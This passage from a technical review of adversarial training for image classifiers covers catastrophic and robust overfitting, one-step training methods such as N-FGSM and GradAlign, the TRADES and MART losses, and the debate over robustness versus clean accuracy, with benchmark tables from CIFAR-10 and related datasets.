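An end-of-epoch check cannot give advance warning of catastrophic overfitting, which builds up in less than an epoch. Teymourian and colleagues proposed a measure that takes little enough computation to run on every batch. FGSM training already computes one gradient to make the attack and another, at the attacked image, to update the weights. Extending the second calculation back to the pixels adds almost no computation, and the cosine between the two pixel gradients indicates how curved the loss surface has become. In one CIFAR-10 run, this cosine began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy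 visibly diverged.

### Why training does not recover

The bent loss surface explains why FGSM stops working, but not why a network that was robust an epoch earlier does not become robust again. Pan's experiments provide direct evidence on this second question. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights themselves. During the collapse, the averaged network stayed robust, with 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

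Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, computing a fresh FGSM attack at each point. After the collapse, the training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. Because the training loss is nearly flat in that direction, its gradient does little to move the weights back. This is the most useful recent account because it rests on a direct measurement and suggests a remedy. It does not explain what starts the drift, and Pan describes the supporting theory as informal.

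Other researchers have examined what the network learns. In a network with a single layer of four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a comparable filter in deep networks.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular pattern triggers. The comparison fits the strange figure of 86.7% accuracy under FGSM, because the attack uses the correct label to compute its pattern and a network could learn to infer the label from that pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network loses almost all the features that several classes share.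 This loss may well be a consequence of the collapse, since the same work finds a similar loss in robust overfitting, which develops gradually.

### Remedies and their price

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, acts on the bend itself. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is random noise within the budget, and the penalty is zero when the gradients are perfectly aligned. With the penalty, FGSM training did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any budget up to 16/255, nor in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. But reducing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM.

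In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested which parts of GradAlign were necessary. Aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients halved the training time and gave better results. They could then drop the alignment and keep only the noise, provided that they added it to the image and did not count it as part of the attack. N-FGSM, published by de Jorge and colleagues the same year, is very similar. It draws the noise from a range wider than the budget, takes one FGSM step from the noisy image, and omits the clipping.

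N-FGSM fits badly with the idea that a random start helps by shortening the change, because its full-size step and lack of clipping make its changes longer than those of plain FGSM. Length therefore can't be the only factor, although the experiment with the 7/255 step shows that it matters when the attack starts from the clean image.

SORA, a method from Teymourian and colleagues, varies the step length on purpose. It gives every pixel value a random step between zero and a maximum, which shrinks when the loss surface bends more. To set the maximum, it measures the fraction of the slope along the attack direction that is left after the step, and keeps a running average v of that fraction. The maximum is a constant divided by 1 − v, up to a fixed cap. If v falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the maximum shrinks from ten times the constant to twice the constant. Teymourian and colleagues report that the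 same settings prevented the collapse on every dataset and network they tried.

To compare such methods fairly in *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than 20 of them, not including SORA, and trained each three times with the same network and schedule and no extra data. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
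|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| Fast-AT | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| Free-AT | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero only because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images. Fast-AT's scores have a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, which suggests that how well it does depends on chance. N-FGSM scores almost as high as GradAlign and takes a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes than CIFAR-10, GradAlign took longer than PGD training and was less robust than N-FGSM. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information from the training attack, is among the strongest one-step methods on all three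 datasets in the benchmark. Its success gives some support to the backdoor account.

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which of their PGD results one compares them with. They say they averaged the weights for every method, yet they list PGD both plain and with averaging, so the plain version presumably lacks it. Averaging adds six points in their results, far more than most changes to the attack. Against PGD with averaged weights, LIET is half a point behind on CIFAR-10, a quarter of a point behind on CIFAR-100 and a tenth of a point ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. The last two gaps are about the size of the variation between runs.

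Using the same network matters in comparisons like this one. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), for example, lists Free-AT at 46.1% on CIFAR-10 with a much wider residual network. It is unclear how much of the difference from Pan and Yao's 44.3% comes from the network and how much from the test.

Claims to have eliminated the collapse need checking on harder data. *Time-Efficient Evaluation* proposes a penalty on abnormal adversarial examples and reports that this eliminates the collapse. In the benchmark results that Pan reprints, a version of this penalty combined with N-FGSM scored 47.4% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

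Pan's remedy follows from the finding about averaged weights. At the end of each epoch, the program tests the current network with ten-step PGD. If accuracy is more than eight points below its previous best, the program replaces the weights with their running average and continues training. In healthy runs, accuracy never dipped more than 6.5 points, while at the start of a collapse it dropped by at least 9.6. When added to a strong one-step method that collapsed in half of its runs, the reset gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack after about an hour of training. This matched PGD training in roughly half the time.

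The reset leaves little margin for error. With a threshold of ten points, one run reset an epoch too late and finished at 7.9%. The reset also did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan had only four CIFAR-10 runs, and he points out that they are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

### Attacks from other networks

A network that trains on attacks against itself can lower its loss by making its gradients useless to the attack. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks trained beforehand. The network being trained cannot affect those networks' gradients, so changing its own loss surface does not weaken their attacks. Bai and colleagues credit the method with reducing the sharp curvature that one-step attacks cause.

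Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to make similar predictions and share adversarial examples, so using several of them may add little variety. Later researchers therefore trained the members of an ensemble to differ. Pang and colleagues made them differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes, and Kariyappa and Qureshi in the directions of their gradients.

Two years before Fast-AT, Tramèr and colleagues had also tried a random start for FGSM, but with a smaller random move and a half-size step. Wong and colleagues repeated that version on MNIST with ten random seeds, and its robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their own version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of less than one point. Both versions used a random start, but the details of the noise and the step decided whether it worked.

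### Whether the strongest attack teaches best

So far a weak attack has been a way to save time. Several groups argued that weaker attacks can also give a better network, at least for part of the training. To test this one needs a measure of how well an attack has done its job, and the number of steps is a crude one. Wang and colleagues proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) in 2019. Let g be the loss gradient at the attacked image and δ the change so far. Under an ℓ∞ budget,

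$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta,\, g\rangle$$

FOSC is the most that the loss could still rise within the budget if it were linear with gradient g. Take an image with two values, a budget of 8 and a gradient of (3, −1). The first term is 8 × (3 + 1) = 32. The change (8, −8) gives 24 + 8 = 32 for the second term, so FOSC is 0 and the linear loss can't rise any further. The change (8, 0) gives 24 for the second term, so FOSC is 8.

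A FOSC value near zero means that the attack has converged, but it may have converged on a weak adversarial example. FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient vanishes, as when an attack stalls on a flat part of the loss surface, so it does not reliably detect gradient masking.

Wang and colleagues concluded that well-converged attacks are unnecessary early in training and may harm the final network, and they tightened the required FOSC as training went on. Cai and colleagues had used a simpler rule to strengthen the attack in 2018. Their curriculum training starts with few PGD steps and adds more whenever the network becomes accurate against the current attack.

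Friendly adversarial training (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) stops the attack on each image soon after the network's label changes. Full-strength PGD can push an image far across the decision boundary, the line where the label changes, and into the region of another class. Stopping early keeps the training image close to the boundary and saves steps, since many images need only a few. Bai and colleagues report that curriculum and friendly training both improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness.

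Other methods let the budget differ between images. If the nearest adversarial example is 3/255 away from one image and 12/255 away from another, a fixed budget of 8/255 may be too large for the first and is too small for the second. Instance-adaptive training (IAAT), by Balaji and colleagues, keeps a separate budget for each image and raises or lowers it depending on whether the network still classifies the attacked image correctly. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), by Ding and colleagues, trains the network to directly increase the distance from each image to the decision boundary.

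In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out that friendly training, IAAT and MMA all stop the attack once the network misclassifies the image. Their method instead uses a target for the loss. The attack starts with a budget of zero and raises it by 2/255 at a time, running three PGD steps at each level, until the loss reaches the target or the budget reaches a maximum. With a target of 1.5, the attack stops once the correct class has a probability of about 22% or less. Training failed to converge when the target was above 2.2, which makes sense because a network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

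Since the method can weaken the attack on easy images separately from strengthening it on hard ones, Yu and colleagues could test each change alone. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested every network at 8/255. The figures are for the best version of each network during training:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD, budget 8/255 | 82.0% | 52.6% | 48.2% |
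| Weaker on easy images, maximum 8/255 | 83.0% | 52.9% | 45.5% |
| Stronger on hard images, maximum 10/255 | 80.8% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Stronger on hard images, maximum 14/255 | 76.8% | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Stronger on hard images, maximum 18/255 | 73.9% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Stronger on hard images, maximum 20/255 | 71.9% | 56.1% | 46.0% |

Training with the weaker attack raises clean accuracy by a point and PGD accuracy slightly, but it lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7 points. When Yu and colleagues added a stronger training method that perturbs the weights as well as the images, weakening the attack on easy images raised PGD accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6. These experiments don't test friendly training itself, which stops the attack when the predicted label changes, not at a fixed loss, but they show why this family of methods should be tested with AutoAttack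 or something equally strong. Yu and colleagues criticise earlier work on the trade-off for relying on PGD.

### What more steps and larger budgets gain

Extra attack steps improve robustness most when the one-step method is simple or the perturbation budget is large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, seven-step PGD was 4.6 points ahead of Fast-AT in the tests of Wong and colleagues. In the benchmark, PGD with averaged weights was 2.7 points ahead of N-FGSM but only 0.5 ahead of LIET. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy of 30.7% for ten-step PGD and 22.2% for Fast-AT, which they had stopped before it collapsed. A second step does not always prevent collapse, as two-step PGD and Free-AT also collapsed in their experiments at the larger budgets.

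Training at a larger budget than the test budget gains little. The best of the 19 strengthened settings that Yu and colleagues tried, with a maximum budget of 14/255 and a loss target of 1.7, reached 48.9% under AutoAttack. That is 0.6 points above standard training, but clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower. The method also takes more computation, since an image that resists the attack throughout goes through seven budget levels of three steps each, or 21 steps. The gain is 4.3 points when the networks are compared at the end of training, because the stronger attack reduces robust overfitting. Keeping the best checkpoint of a standard network gives a larger gain than that and requires no extra attack steps.

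The size of the network also limits the budget. At 40/255, training broke down for Yu and colleagues' ResNet-18 but proceeded normally for a wider and deeper network.

### Matching the attack to the available computing time

If training is limited to two passes per update, N-FGSM is the sensible default at perturbation budgets around 8/255. It is as fast as Fast-AT, and its results on CIFAR-10 varied far less between runs. N-FGSM may be unnecessary at very small budgets, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet with plain FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, so practices adopted on CIFAR-10 do not always carry over to ImageNet.

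LIET takes about a third more time and closes most of the remaining gap to PGD. If eight to eleven passes are available, PGD with seven to ten steps and averaged weights is the safer choice, because it has fewer settings to tune and its results hardly varied between runs. It is also the better choice at perturbation budgets near 16/255, where simple one-step methods fall well behind. None of these comparisons supports using more than ten steps. Spare time is better spent on a second and third run with different random seeds, since a one-step method that works once may collapse the next time.

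Anyone who trains with a one-step attack should test the current weights after every epoch by attacking held-out images with at least ten PGD steps. Testing only the averaged weights can miss a collapse or detect it late. In the CIFAR-10 runs that Pan examined, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights, or not at all. Training should go back to an earlier version of the network if PGD accuracy drops by eight points or more, clean accuracy jumps suddenly, or FGSM accuracy overtakes clean accuracy. The finished network should still be tested with AutoAttack, because one of the collapsed runs kept a high PGD score on the held-out images after it had lost its robustness on the test set.

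## Choosing the loss and accounting for lost clean accuracy

The loss determines what the network should output for a training image that an attack has altered. In PGD training, the network must give the altered image its original label, and the loss does not use the unaltered image. The main alternatives use both versions, which lets whoever trains the network choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

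### Splitting the robust error

The best-known alternative is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, based on a simple identity. Robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed change. If the network gets an image wrong even when nobody has altered it, the image counts towards the natural error. If the network gets it right but a decision boundary lies within the budget, the image counts towards the boundary error. No image can count towards both, so

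$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Mądry and colleagues' wide network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its natural error was 12.7% and its robust error at least 54.2%, which leaves a boundary error of at least 41.5%. About three quarters of the known failures were images that the network classified correctly without the attack.

Reducing either natural error or robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line from 0 to 1, cut into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

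### The TRADES loss

TRADES replaces the two errors with quantities that a network can minimise by gradient descent:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} D\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image, and x′ is any allowed alteration of that image. L is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms.

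Suppose there are two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked one. Network B gives it 0.6 on both. A's cross-entropy is 0.22 and its divergence is 0.19, while B's are 0.51 and 0. With a weight of 1 on the divergence, A has the lower loss (0.42 against 0.51). With a weight of 6, A's loss rises to 1.38 and B has the lower loss, although B gives the correct class a lower probability on the clean image.

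The training attack now searches for the largest difference between the two predictions and doesn't use the label. The divergence has its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a tiny random perturbation of that image. Unlabelled images can also contribute to the second term.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and 20-step PGD:

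| Weight 1/λ | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Increasing it from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by one point and lowers clean accuracy by two. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights.

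The theory behind TRADES covers two-class problems. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error, and showed that no bound can be tighter for every data distribution. They describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic. *THAT* (2021) criticises the KL term because, on datasets with many classes, classes with almost no probability can dominate it. It proposes comparing the network's internal features for the clean and attacked images instead. Adversarial logit pairing, which Engstrom and colleagues found faulty, also pulls the outputs for clean and attacked images together.

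### Giving misclassified images more weight

The second term of the TRADES loss pulls the predictions on the clean and attacked images together even when the clean prediction is wrong, as Bai and colleagues pointed out. If the network classifies a clean picture of a cat as a dog, this term trains it to classify the attacked picture as a dog too.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much misclassified images matter. They trained a small network with ten-step PGD, then selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly. Retraining the network without attacking the misclassified images sharply reduced its robust accuracy, while leaving the other group unattacked had little effect. Using FGSM instead of PGD on the misclassified images also had little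 effect, but adding a KL term to the loss on those images improved robustness considerably.

Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), therefore keeps the ordinary PGD attack and changes the loss to

$$-\ln p_y(x') \;-\; \ln\!\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where p_k is the probability of class k and y is the correct class. The first term is the loss of PGD training. The next penalises a single strong rival. If the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and one wrong class has the other 0.5, this term adds 0.69, but if nine wrong classes share the 0.5 equally, it adds only 0.06. The last term is the TRADES penalty multiplied by the probability that the network gives to wrong classes on the clean image. An image with a correct-class probability of 0.2 gets a factor of 0.8, eight times the factor for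 an image with a probability of 0.9.

MART thus pulls the two predictions together more strongly on misclassified images. Unlike TRADES, it also trains the model to give the attacked image its true label, so the stronger pull need not worsen the problem with the cat.

### How the losses compare

In the original experiments with the wide network, TRADES with a weight of 1 beat PGD training on both clean accuracy (88.6% against 87.3%) and robust accuracy (49.1% against 47.0%). With a weight of 6, it reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy. The odd 84.03% that Bai and colleagues list for TRADES belongs to the network with a weight of 1. That network scored only 49.1% under PGD, so the attack behind the higher figure was weak.

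Wang and colleagues compared all three losses on the same kind of wide network at 8/255. The margin-attack column gives accuracy under a version of PGD that maximises Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class.

| Training loss | Clean | PGD, 20 steps, best checkpoint | PGD, 20 steps, last checkpoint | Margin attack, best checkpoint |
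|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.3% | 52.7% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 56.4% | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| MART | 84.2% | 58.6% | 57.4% | 54.6% |

TRADES beats PGD training by 3.7 points under ordinary PGD but by only 1.3 under the margin attack, and its clean accuracy is three points lower. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, TRADES scores 53.1% and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0%. These networks were trained separately, though, and Wang and colleagues' best checkpoints suggest that the loss function accounts for only part of the nine-point gap.

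MART's advantage is less secure. According to the code page, *Code for ICLR2020* (2020), the released network of the design listed on RobustBench was trained on 500,000 extra unlabelled images. The fair comparison is therefore with robust self-training, which used the TRADES loss with the same amount of extra data and the same type of network. Wang and colleagues reported 65.0% robust accuracy for MART and 63.1% for robust self-training under 20-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, MART's RobustBench entry has 56.3%, compared with 59.5% for robust self-training. The released MART network may come from a different run than the published results, since its clean accuracy is 1.2 points higher. Even so, the drop of nearly nine points between the two tests suggests that part of MART's lead under PGD came from making that attack less effective. TRADES is the safer choice, and its weight gives direct control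 over the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

### Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

All three losses leave clean accuracy well below the 95% that ordinary training reaches on CIFAR-10. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 existing ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be fooled by smaller changes to an image. This correlation can't show that accuracy and robustness must conflict, but Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a case in which they provably do in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018).

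In their example the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Suppose there are also 100 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with unit variance and a mean of 0.3 times the label. A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The mean of that average is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

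An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3. Their average then gives the right label only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4 at worst and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

This tradeoff holds however the classifier combines the features. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time can follow it in at most a fifth of those cases (5% × 0.2 = 1%). In the rest, it must follow the weak features. In the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, an attacker can alter the weak features to create exactly the same disagreement, and the classifier will again follow the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 95% × 0.2, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit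 is 76%.

More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. The proof cannot show whether photographs resemble this example.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 within the training set and 0.220 from the test set to the training set, while twice the usual perturbation budget is 0.062. The smallest distance was also more than twice the budget on MNIST, on a subset of ImageNet and, after they removed three faulty images, on a set of photographed house numbers.

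If whole classes are this far apart, giving each input the label of the nearest class yields a perfect classifier. An attacked CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the label can't change. The theorem does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' example because the classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues' theorem is sound, but their measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. They acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full distributions, and samples with many features tend to be far apart anyway. If someone drew 50,000 samples from the example with 100 weak features and measured them the same way, the closest pair with opposite labels would be about 2 apart, well over twice the budget of 0.6. This dataset would also pass the test, even though no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on fresh samples from its source.

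The nearest-class rule also requires knowing every image that a class could contain. A training set contains only some of them, so a new cat may well be closer to a dog in the training set than to any of the cats. Yang and colleagues' own networks also did worse on new images. A PGD-trained network correctly classified 99.8% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images and about 93% of the attacked ones, so it could fit both. On test images, its accuracy fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust test accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy. This supports their view that much of the loss comes from poor generalisation.

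If adversarial training loses clean accuracy because it has too little data, more data should help. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) presents an artificial problem in which the robust solution has to fit a staircase. Adversarial training does worse than ordinary training on clean data there because the training points are too sparse to determine the staircase's shape, and the gap shrinks as points are added. Raghunathan and colleagues developed the idea in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) using robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained network labels a large set of unlabelled images and a second network then trains robustly on these and the original data.

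For linear regression, they proved that this method reaches the best possible robust error with no increase in standard error. On CIFAR-10, it reduced both errors compared with plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set they tried. But the dispute is about how robust networks compare with ordinarily trained ones, and a network from the earlier work on robust self-training has 89.7% clean accuracy on RobustBench, still five points below the ordinary network listed there.

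*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang et al., 2022) attributes the lost clean accuracy to the usual definition of robust error. In the striped-line example, the classifier that follows the stripes gives every altered point the label that is true at its new position, yet the usual definition counts all these answers as errors because it requires the original point's label. Pang and colleagues proposed comparing the network's prediction on an altered input with the correct answer for that input.

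This removes the conflict by definition when an attack changes the correct answer. Such cases probably explain little of the loss on CIFAR-10, where a cat still looks like a cat after a change of 8/255. The results on RobustBench, which uses the usual definition, fit this reading. With a million synthetic images and a WideResNet-28-10, their network has 88.6% clean and 61.0% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 60.7% for an earlier network with the same design and number of synthetic images. With a larger network, their method gained half a point of clean accuracy and lost almost a point of robust accuracy.

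The leaderboard is now better evidence on the dispute than any of the proofs. In the April 2026 version, the leading single network has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy, after training with 300 million synthetic images. The ordinary network has 94.8% clean accuracy, but it is much smaller and would score higher at equal size. Most of the eight-point loss that Mądry and colleagues saw was therefore avoidable at this budget. Nobody has shown a network whose robust accuracy comes near its clean accuracy, which Yang and colleagues' theorem implies is possible.

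Papers on new training methods continue to claim gains in both clean and robust accuracy. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that also train on images altered to make the network more confident in the right answer. It finds that such images shift the network's attention from the object to the background. Its method estimates whether the background in each image helps or misleads, and corrects the training target accordingly. The paper reports higher clean and robust accuracy than other adversarially trained networks with the same design, data and schedule. This comparison doesn't show how much clean accuracy the method still loses relative to ordinary training.

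### Mixing two networks

A mixed classifier takes a weighted average of the probabilities from an accurate network and a robust one, so that a single network doesn't have to be both. Suppose the robust network has 60% of the weight. On a clean picture of a cat, the accurate network gives "cat" 0.99, while the robust one wrongly gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.55. The mixture gives "cat" 0.67 and classifies the picture correctly. Under attack, the accurate network may put all its probability on "dog". If the robust network still gives "cat" 0.9, the mixture gives it 0.54 and is still correct. If the robust network gives "cat" only 0.7, the mixture gives it 0.42 and is wrong, although the robust network alone would have been right.

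The result therefore depends on how confident the robust network is when it is right. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, applies a nonlinear function to the outputs before mixing them, without further training either network. It reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Its robust network is a WideResNet-70-16 that used 50 million synthetic images. A single network matching that description has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. If it is the same network, mixing raised clean accuracy by about two points and lowered robust accuracy by about one. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method, adds a third network to set the mixture and reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy.

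The exchange is favourable, but it requires training and storing both a 152-layer residual network and the large robust one, and running each image through both. Mixtures are also harder to test. MixedNUTS had 70.08% accuracy under AutoAttack alone and 69.71% under an attack adapted to the method.

### Robustness that differs between classes

Adversarial training can create gaps between classes in both clean and robust accuracy. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes two studies that found such gaps, and one of the studies matches the 2021 work of Xu and colleagues.

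A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take two equally common classes on a line, an easy one centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a hard one centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is a single threshold between them, and the attacker can move each point by 0.5. Ordinary training puts the threshold where the average clean error is lowest, and adversarial training puts it where the average robust error is lowest:

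| Training | Clean error, easy class | Clean error, hard class | Robust error, easy class | Robust error, hard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Adversarial training lowers the average robust error from 25.3% to 23.0% by moving the threshold towards the hard class. This raises the hard class's error on both clean and attacked inputs and lowers the easy class's error on both. Before adversarial training, the two classes had almost the same robust error.

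Weaker classes can be given more weight in the loss, but one of the studies in *A.I. Robustness* found that adjusting these weights during training reduced overall performance. In the example, any move of the threshold back towards the easy class must likewise raise the average robust error, because adversarial training has already minimised it. Image backgrounds may also contribute to the differences between classes. When Luo and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class, accuracy fell considerably for some classes and rose slightly for others, so a method that suppresses backgrounds in every image will favour some classes over others.

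Yang and colleagues suggested a stricter goal of preserving accuracy on every class separately. Anyone who compares losses can check this by reporting the clean and robust accuracy of the worst class beside the two averages. This requires no further attacks, since those already run have produced a result for every test image.

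## Overfitting, training data and model size

A network can withstand attacks on its training images and still fail against attacks on new ones, as Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained network did. The size of this gap depends on when training stops, a few routine settings, and the amount of training data.

### Robust overfitting

An ordinary image classifier's test error usually keeps falling or levels off during long training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training can instead lower robust accuracy on test images. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide residual network, ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8%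 shortly after the first cut and then declined to 48.6%, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it appears under the same attack that training uses, so only held-out images reveal it. Clean accuracy gives no warning either, since it rose by half a point on CIFAR-10 while robust accuracy fell by eight. The same decline occurred on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), on CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and on ImageNet:

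| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures are the least certain. Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train a released network, and the accuracy in its last epochs had a standard deviation of nine points.

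Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline and gave a lower peak. Wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained. Rice and colleagues then tried the standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18, tuning the strength of each. ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation penalise the absolute values and the squares of the weights, respectively. Cutout masks a random square of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier has labelled.

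| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Semi-supervised | 59.8% | 52.9% |

For early stopping, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them. Its test score was within 0.2 points of the best version's, so there is no need to choose using test images, which would inflate the reported result. Only extra data raised the peak by more than half a point. The semi-supervised method's low final figure reflects large swings between epochs more than a steady decline.

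In theory, a large network may fit its adversarial training data and still generalise. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) constructed such networks for good-quality data with well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation budget, although they concluded that some gap between robust training and test performance is inevitable. Their construction does not show that gradient descent would find such a network.

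### How early stopping matched newer methods

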